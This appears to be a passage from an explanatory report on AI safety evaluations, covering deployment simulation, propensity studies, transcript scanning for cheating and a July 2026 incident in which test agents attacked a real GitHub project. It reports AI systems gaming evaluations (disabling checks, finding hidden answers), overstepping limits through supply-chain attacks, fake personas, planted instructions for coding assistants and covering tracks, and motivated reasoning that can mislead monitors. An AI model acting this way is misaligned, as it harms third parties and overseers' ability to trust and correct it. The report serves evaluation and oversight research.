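The figures come from cheema (2026), who objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because if awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audits, readers need to know whether it made those choices better or worse. The 43% is also one model's judgement about another's internals, so it may be too high or too low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of a test doesn't reliably predict whether the model will mention the test or how strongly its output will reflect it.

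### Tests built from real conversations

A tester who starts from real use has much less to imitate. Deployment simulation, the method OpenAI used to forecast GPT-5.6's failures, takes real conversations and has the new model write the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They also measured how much the simulations looked like tests to GPT-5.2.

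| What GPT-5.2 did | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Two groups of alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified the transcript as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% |
| Mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% |
| Reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% and 76.0% |

By these measures, the simulations are close to indistinguishable from real use, a much better result than any published for an artificial alignment scenario. This is partly because the tasks are ordinary. The models UK AISI tested also struggled to recognise ordinary tasks in its scaffold as tests, but they did recognise the sabotage scenarios.

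When the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, for GPT-5.4, the simulations were more accurate than a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate on average, because many of the rates had hardly changed.

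The most relevant case for finding unexpected behaviour is what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI had not predicted this, but Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew what had happened. The method then badly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

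Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on a changing world. If an agent deletes a file, later commands have to behave as though the file is gone. OpenAI used a language model to imitate the tools and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. A second model tried to pick the real transcript from a pair. It mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those aids. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI nevertheless warned in December that inconsistent tool results can reveal even simulations built from real conversations, as Infobae reports.

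This method, too, will probably miss very rare failures, such as one that happens once in 10 million conversations when the simulation covers one million. OpenAI looks for some of these with auditing agents, which use a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records. But an auditing agent looks for the worst case, so its findings don't show how common the behaviour is in real use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes.

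The largest obstacle for governments is access to private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges companies usually can't share with outside evaluators. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to roughly compare ordinary chat models from different companies. WildChat is less useful for testing agents because its chats contain little of the work agents now do.

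An institute can also use its own logs, as UK AISI did with Claude Code. Those logs cover only what its staff do, but the institute doesn't need a company's permission to collect them or worry that the company has selected them. Neither source covers situations that haven't happened yet, such as a model overseeing the training of its own replacement with nobody checking. Testers still have to invent those situations.

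### Varying the situation to see what drives behaviour

Testers who must invent situations can rely less on realism if they change one detail and see whether the model misbehaves more or less, rather than estimate how often it misbehaves. UK AISI published a study of this kind in April 2026, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which covered 23 models in 11 environments and collected more than 600,000 samples. In one environment, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and finds one that recommends getting rid of the assistant. The researchers checked whether it suppressed the message.

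They varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they would matter to an agent pursuing aims of its own:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted
- whether the model faced replacement or restriction
- whether a human would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would work
- whether its reasoning was private.

The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about acting independently or avoiding misconduct.

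They then estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic regression. If *p* is the probability that a model misbehaves in a given environment, the regression has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)

Here *b* is the starting level for that model and environment, *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors, and each *c* is the effect of a setting. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The researchers use odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

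Strategic and non-strategic factors explained behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's wishes, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. More capable models were somewhat more sensitive to goal conflicts but did not behave more strategically overall. Individual models varied a lot, and the researchers are less confident about trends across models than about effects within a single model.

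This kind of evidence helps testers interpret a dramatic result, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown. The model may have a tendency towards self-preservation, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could push the model into almost anything. Seeing the behaviour again in the same scenario doesn't show which explanation is right. But if the model still interferes when it is no longer under threat, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

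Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they had to adjust the scenarios until some appeared. If they had adjusted only a scenario containing a threat, they would have ended up with a version that produced misbehaviour partly by chance. Any change to that version, including removing the threat, would tend to reduce the misbehaviour, and they would have credited the threat with an effect it didn't have. To avoid this, they tried each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

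Even so, the researchers tuned the scenarios to produce misbehaviour, so the absolute rates are little guide to how often models misbehave in real use. Much of the misbehaviour was also fairly mild, and the researchers say that separating strategic from non-strategic factors is a judgement call.

Comparing two versions of a scenario reduces the problem of evaluation awareness but doesn't remove it. If a model is equally suspicious of both versions, its suspicion can't easily explain why it behaves differently in them. But some changes also affect suspicion. In the sabotage study, threatening to replace the Opus 4.5 snapshot generally made it more suspicious. If such a threat makes a model both more inclined to resist and more careful because it suspects a test, the two effects could cancel out, and the threat would seem to have no effect. Testers should therefore measure suspicion in each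 version, and be cautious about concluding that a change had no effect if suspicion also changed.

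## Reading the transcripts

Testers can miss a model's misbehaviour even when a test records it, because the transcripts are too long to read. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an exercise in which the institute ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking tasks and collected 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. If half were that long, reading those at one per working day would take one person about 13 years.

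Testers usually report the share of runs in which the model succeeded, which leaves out how it succeeded or why it failed. One agent in the exercise refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts these attempts as failures, as if the model had tried and lacked the skill. It also counts successful cheating as skill.

Reading a few transcripts at random is a good way to learn about common behaviour, but CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss something as infrequent as cheating. If 5 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating and a tester reads 50 at random, they have about a 23% chance of seeing any of the five.

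### How testers search the records

The institutes now use language models to do most of the searching. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure that draws on the experience of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and others. CAISI contributed lessons from its own search for cheating, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. After choosing a question and reading some transcripts by hand, testers go through a loop:

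1. A language model scans every transcript against written criteria and flags those that seem to match.
2. People read the flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms.
3. People also read a random sample of the transcripts that the scan did not flag, to see what it missed.
4. The testers revise the criteria to deal with both kinds of mistake, then scan again.

Dubois and colleagues read some of the failed runs on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, after models scored surprisingly low. In some of these runs, models had called the work too dangerous or stopped halfway. A keyword search for terms such as "sorry" missed clear refusals because models phrased them in many ways. The researchers then had a language model sort the transcripts into four groups, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It chose the right group for 99% of the 400 samples that a researcher had labelled.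 While checking these results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable, so they added this to their definition of an indirect refusal.

Refusals are among the easiest behaviours to recognise, so the 99% figure doesn't show how well a scan finds cheating or sabotage. Dubois and colleagues note that scans work better on explicit signs than on subtle ones. Scanning models can overlook things in the middle of a long transcript, report things that aren't there, or start doing the task in the transcript themselves. They may also favour text from models similar to themselves, which is a problem when a tester uses one company's model to judge another from the same company. Testers can reduce these errors by splitting up long transcripts, requiring the scanning model to cite supporting passages, and comparing the judgements of several models.

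CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that used three language models to review transcripts. Each model received the transcript, the official score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count. It rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. The list included an "other" category for cheating that didn't fit the known types. That category is the most important part of the tool for finding unexpected behaviour, but it depends on a language model recognising cheating that the list doesn't describe.

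CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that flag, for example, every internet search or every solution that differs from the intended one. People can discard false alarms later, but they will probably never read a transcript that the reviewers did not flag.

Software has made the loop easier to run. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool, built with Meridian Labs, that can scan thousands of transcripts in parallel. In October 2026, AISI added Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

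### False alarms and misses

A false positive is a run that the scan flags by mistake, and a false negative is a run that it should have flagged but didn't. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 runs, 50 of which contain cheating.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Runs without cheating | 50 (false positives) | 900 | 950 |
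| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flagged runs are false alarms, even though the scan wrongly flags only 5% of the honest runs. This happens whenever honest runs greatly outnumber the others, so testers can't just report the number of flags. It also explains how every flagged run that people checked in UK AISI's sabotage study could turn out to be a false alarm.

After reading all 90 flagged runs, the testers know of 40 cases of cheating and would report a rate of 4%. The true rate is 5%. To find the other ten cases, they have to read transcripts that the scan did not flag. If they read 100 of those 910 at random, they have about a 31% chance of finding no cheating at all. If they find one case, their best estimate is that the scan missed about nine, but the real number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50. To narrow that range, they have to read many more transcripts,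 although the scan was meant to reduce the amount of reading.

### UK AISI's study of cheating

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had tested for cheating had attempted it. The institute defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit, whatever the model intended. The tasks came from the institute's cyber tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a simulated system. The tests allowed hacking only within limits, and the testers did not prompt any model to cheat.

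The five rates come from The Decoder, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly two and a half to three percentage points. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. Sometimes a model tried more than one method in the same run.

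A language model did the counting by reading each run's reasoning and actions, then labelling both the whole run and individual actions. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives and estimated its false negatives by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. The post gives no figure for how much it missed. Any such figure would probably be too low, because the test used only cheating that people had spotted, and subtler cheating may escape both people and the monitor.

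UK AISI calls its rates lower bounds for this reason. A rate is a lower bound only if the monitor misses more cheating runs than it wrongly flags. That seems likely after so many revisions, but the institute doesn't say that people confirmed every flagged run. It says that people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. This assurance is useful, but it can cover only cheating that a reviewer would recognise.

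#### No clear trend with capability

More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. The institute thinks cheating depends more on how a company trains a model, including its alignment training, than on raw ability. Five models from two companies are too few to settle this, and there is some contrary evidence. CAISI's *Background* cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

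Both findings could be right. A more capable model finds the honest solution to a solvable task more often, so it has less need to cheat. It is also better at finding ways to cheat, and cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

Even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, the risk could rise, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work.

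#### The misconfigured task

Because of a configuration mistake, UK AISI set one model an impossible task. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach the institute's own testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Unlike the July 2026 incident in which agents acted against real people and organisations, this attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but the institute says it could have worked against less secure systems.

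The institute has since tightened its security. It could also scan transcripts for the cause. A sample question for Inspect Scout from UK AISI has the scanning model look for misconfigurations that stop an agent from completing its task. If testers catch a broken task early, they can withdraw it before more models spend hours trying to get round it. But withdrawing it also removes a situation that revealed something important about a model, so it may be worth rebuilding some impossible tasks on purpose, in a closed environment.

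### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

UK AISI tried asking models whether they had cheated, which could save testers a lot of reading, but found the answers unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it.

The institute accepts that some of these models may have misunderstood the rules. That matters for judging the models' honesty, but it makes little difference for detecting cheating, because a confused model and a lying one would both give the wrong answer.

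Testers can also look for cheating in a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this might work because developers mostly reward a model for its final answer and don't directly supervise the reasoning that leads to it. The reasoning may therefore reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

In the UK study, however, models often cheated without reasoning about it. In other runs, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Opus 4.7 chooses how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the action that counted as cheating. The institute could study the reasoning of only three models because it lacked full access to that of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

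Reasoning is useful when a transcript includes it, because it can show that a model had identified an action as forbidden. But testers can't treat missing reasoning as evidence that the model did nothing wrong, so they have to check what it did.

### CAISI's search of its old transcripts

The American centre had looked for cheating several months earlier, in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman, who published the results in December 2025, define cheating more broadly than UK AISI does. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task actually works, in a way that invalidates the measurement. A model can do this without breaking any stated rule.

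In *solution contamination*, the model gets information that gives away the answer, while in *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
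| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are much lower than the British ones, mainly because they count only cheating that solved the task. People checked each of these successes. Failed attempts were far more common. CAISI reports that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none ever guessed correctly. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not show that cheating increased between 2025 and 2026.

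The high figure for CVE-Bench was partly due to loopholes in particular tasks. Several models found the same ones, which suggests that the scorer was easy to exploit. On Cybench, the centre found only four successes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

CAISI's instructions were partly at fault. They had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online, or that they had to use the specified flaw in CVE-Bench. They had also banned looking up any additional information, which was too strict because human researchers would normally download and inspect the software's source code. CAISI rewrote the rules, took coding tests offline and limited cyber tests to approved websites and software installation. The clearer rules also reduced false positives in its transcript reviews.

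The British definition is more useful for predicting whether a model will respect an employer's limits at work. The American definition is better for deciding whether to believe a score, since an answer found online inflates the score even if nobody had forbidden the search. Testers need to know which definition a published rate uses, especially when comparing models across the two institutes.

### What cheating does to a score

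METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a capability score can depend on how testers treat cheating. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

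Sol accessed hidden tests in one task and hidden source code containing the answer in another. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
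| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those attempts, and 70% if they count cheating as success. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, so the choice determines whether this task is beyond the model's horizon, at it or within it.

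None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

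METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be correct, but because METR's own measurement was in doubt, it had to rely partly on figures from the company whose model it was testing.

METR also took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring caught enough of this for the company to share incidents with METR. METR thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That inference is reasonable if the model is careless about everything it does, but weaker if it cheats openly on coding tasks and takes more care when the stakes are higher. The incidents OpenAI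 reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* argued that people may become less able to oversee AI models. METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

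## Investigating a surprise: the July 2026 incident at the UK institute

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests took action against real people and organisations on the open internet. A network alarm alerted the institute before anyone had read the transcripts. The agents' actions were the most serious misbehaviour UK AISI has reported, and they happened during a routine capability test that was not designed to look for such behaviour.

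### The test and the alert

The exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Starting on 25 July, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs on the two ranges. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that each agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden string of text. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It gave no rules for using the internet.

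The agents had internet access because UK AISI wanted them to download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice in tests of a model's maximum capabilities. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

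On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that this looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within about an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

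That was a fast response to the alert, but the behaviour had started as early as 25 July. A timeline of the main run, reproduced by Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours. The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor. If the agent had used only an ordinary connection, the testers might not have known about the behaviour until they reviewed the transcripts.

Over the next few days, staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. They told OpenAI on 3 August and published their account the next day, after working with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. The institute also started looking for similar behaviour in its older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing almost four million messages.

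### What the agents did

Most of the activity came from one agent, based on Claude Mythos 5. After searching the internet for words related to its task, it found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. AISI describes four main kinds of behaviour:

- *Attempted tampering with public software.* The agent tried to get malicious code into the project, which would have been a supply-chain attack.
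- *False identities and pressure.* It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.
- *Attempts to deceive other people and AI tools.* It sent people deceptive messages, some with harmful files, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.
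- *Messages to other agents.* It publicly offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and told them how to reuse its accounts and materials. Later agents found these and used them.

The most serious attempts failed. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Red Sky Alliance adds that GitHub doesn't run automatic checks on a newcomer's first proposal until a maintainer approves them, which gave the maintainer a chance to catch the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent, and that a more capable agent might get past it.

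It is unclear from the transcripts whether the agent knew that its targets were real. It called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, but it also covered its tracks, which it would have had less reason to do if it thought everyone was fictional. It may, however, have treated the cover-up as part of the exercise. In August, AISI said only that the evidence was mixed.

### What the counts can support

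| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The shares are calculated from AISI's counts. Red Sky Alliance notes that AISI cautions against treating its count of 19 actions as a rate.

If the runs were independent, nine affected runs in 43 would imply that Mythos 5's true rate was between about 11% and 35%, at 95% confidence. If Mythos 5 and Sol were also equally likely to misbehave, there would be only about a 2% chance of Sol having at most one of the ten affected runs.

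But the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. OpenAI reports that Sol reused a GitHub access token left by another company's agent, so Sol's run might have gone differently if Mythos 5 had not run first. A single agent's decision could even have led to all ten affected runs. The runs also shared flaws in the test set-up, which could have led several agents to behave similarly.

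Another finding is that agents from two companies, in separate runs, copied and built on each other's unsanctioned work without anyone asking them to. Testers could not have observed this if they had isolated every agent.

### How far the test was to blame

AISI says that the agents were basically trying to complete their task, and it names several features of the test that contributed to the incident. These features don't all explain the same part of what happened.

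The agents could reach real people because they had internet access. Willison was surprised that the institute had used no network restrictions, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the safety filters were also off. But access alone doesn't explain why an agent would choose to attack a stranger. The five models with no recorded violations had the same access, although their 44 runs in total are too few to rule out a violation rate of several per cent.

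The difficulty of the task comes closer to explaining why agents attacked outside targets. A configuration mistake in some runs led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and its earlier misconfigured cheating task fits that pattern. But some agents attacked outside targets even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. The mistake probably made the behaviour more common, but it can't have been the only cause.

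The institute had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). It had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need these instructions. The instructions were partly at fault, but the prompt did list which networks were in scope, and a human security tester would not take the absence of a rule about GitHub as permission to deceive a stranger there.

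The lack of live monitoring let the behaviour continue, though it can't have caused it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that this was the failure common to the recent incidents at AISI and several companies. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said.

Other experts disagreed about how much to blame the model. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and warned that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes even though their makers have huge financial incentives to prevent it. He also called AISI's experiment good science, apart from the missing monitoring.

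Mitchell is right about the consequences, since the agents could not have contacted anyone if the institute had kept them offline. Her explanation accounts less well for their choice of target, because the institute asked them to hack a particular set of simulated networks and they attacked someone else. The public can't get Mythos 5 in the configuration the institute tested, but many companies will give agents difficult tasks, internet access and incomplete rules.

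### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, the institute published a follow-up by the researchers who led its earlier studies of sabotage and the causes of misbehaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model had made an honest mistake about its targets.

They took advantage of how agents handle long tasks. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The experiment had four steps:

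1. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and corrected wording that wrongly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Software with no internet connection imitated the results of its actions, so nothing it did could reach anyone.
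4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person, or whether it was within the rules.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model may not have completed an attack in every run.

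The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. It continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three runs, which are worrying, but the instruction stopped the other 22, whereas 16 clarifications about the target had stopped none. The missing prohibition therefore looks like a more important cause of the July incident than it did in August. The result also suggests that Mythos 5 responded much more to being told what not to do than to the reasons for not doing it. Operators can't rely on prohibitions alone, because they can't prohibit behaviour they haven't anticipated.

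Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. The seventh model in the main comparison, Opus 5.5, never did. But the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most a slight one in the rest.

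### "Motivated reasoning"

Models explicitly reasoned about possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. When they did consider harm, they often decided that the target was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasons models gave for that conclusion and judged 15 kinds clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the presence of a file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34%, it argued circularly that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must have meant it to attack the project. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although the actual year was 2026.

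Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid reasons than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. The reasons also all supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, even when they used bad arguments to reach the conclusions they needed. They couldn't test this directly because they lacked information about Anthropic's training process.

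The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it appears. The maintainer really was a person, so a model that said so could give good reasons and had little need for bad ones. Repeating the experiment with a simulated target would test whether models argue just as badly that it is real when that answer suits the task. The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is the stronger result because it doesn't have this problem.

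Motivated reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning in transcripts. If the model writes that its victim is a character in an exercise, the monitor may believe it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's view that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident at the company. A monitor that checks the model's actions against the permitted targets is harder to mislead.

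### Anthropic's own analysis

Anthropic had promised an in-depth analysis in August and published it on the same day as the institute's. The two teams shared and discussed their findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Their analyses were therefore separate but not completely independent.

When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Both organisations therefore found that the attack was repeatable, at least from that stage of the task onwards. The replays can't measure how often Mythos 5 would reach that stage from a fresh start.

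The results differ more for the other models. Anthropic's figures make Mythos 5 look like an outlier, while the institute found that most of the models it tested frequently continued the attack. One possible reason is that Anthropic measured how often a model *started* the attack, while the institute's summaries put each model in the middle of a plan that Mythos 5 had already made. A model may continue a plan it would not have come up with itself. The institute also counted preparation. Anthropic's measure is probably more useful to a company deciding whether to trust a model with a new task, while the institute's is more relevant to a company whose agents take over one another's work.

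Anthropic and the institute also stress different lessons about oversight. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express, though it accepted that the underlying failures were not specific to cyber tests. The institute warned that motivated reasoning could make monitoring less reliable. Both claims can be true, because the monitor Anthropic expected to fail was one of several systems, and that expectation concerned a different incident. But nobody outside Anthropic has shown that its systems would have caught the July attack.

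UK AISI, which had designed the flawed test, and Anthropic, which had trained the model, each had some reason to shift the blame. Both accounts are more credible because the institute published its own mistakes and Anthropic accepted that its model was at fault.

### From one incident to a standing test

While that investigation was under way, the institute turned the incident into a test it could run on any model. Researchers used an automated process to write 100 scenarios based on the incident's main elements: a hard cyber challenge, a summary of failed attempts and a tempting target outside the rules. Petri, the auditing tool that UK AISI had already adapted for its sabotage study, simulates the rest. A scorer records how far each model gets through five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

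The institute published its first results on 28 September, two months after the alert, in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). In simulations, a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it often reasoned about whether the attack was in scope and then attacked anyway, sometimes after classifying an outside target as permitted.

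By October, Järviniemi and colleagues had results for eight models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
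| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last column affects how reassuring the low rates are. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it found no practical way to attack. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attack, and the higher rates for OpenAI's two later models are consistent with that. Opus 4.8's rate is probably an underestimate, because 153 of its 200 runs ran out of room for text before reaching the turn limit.

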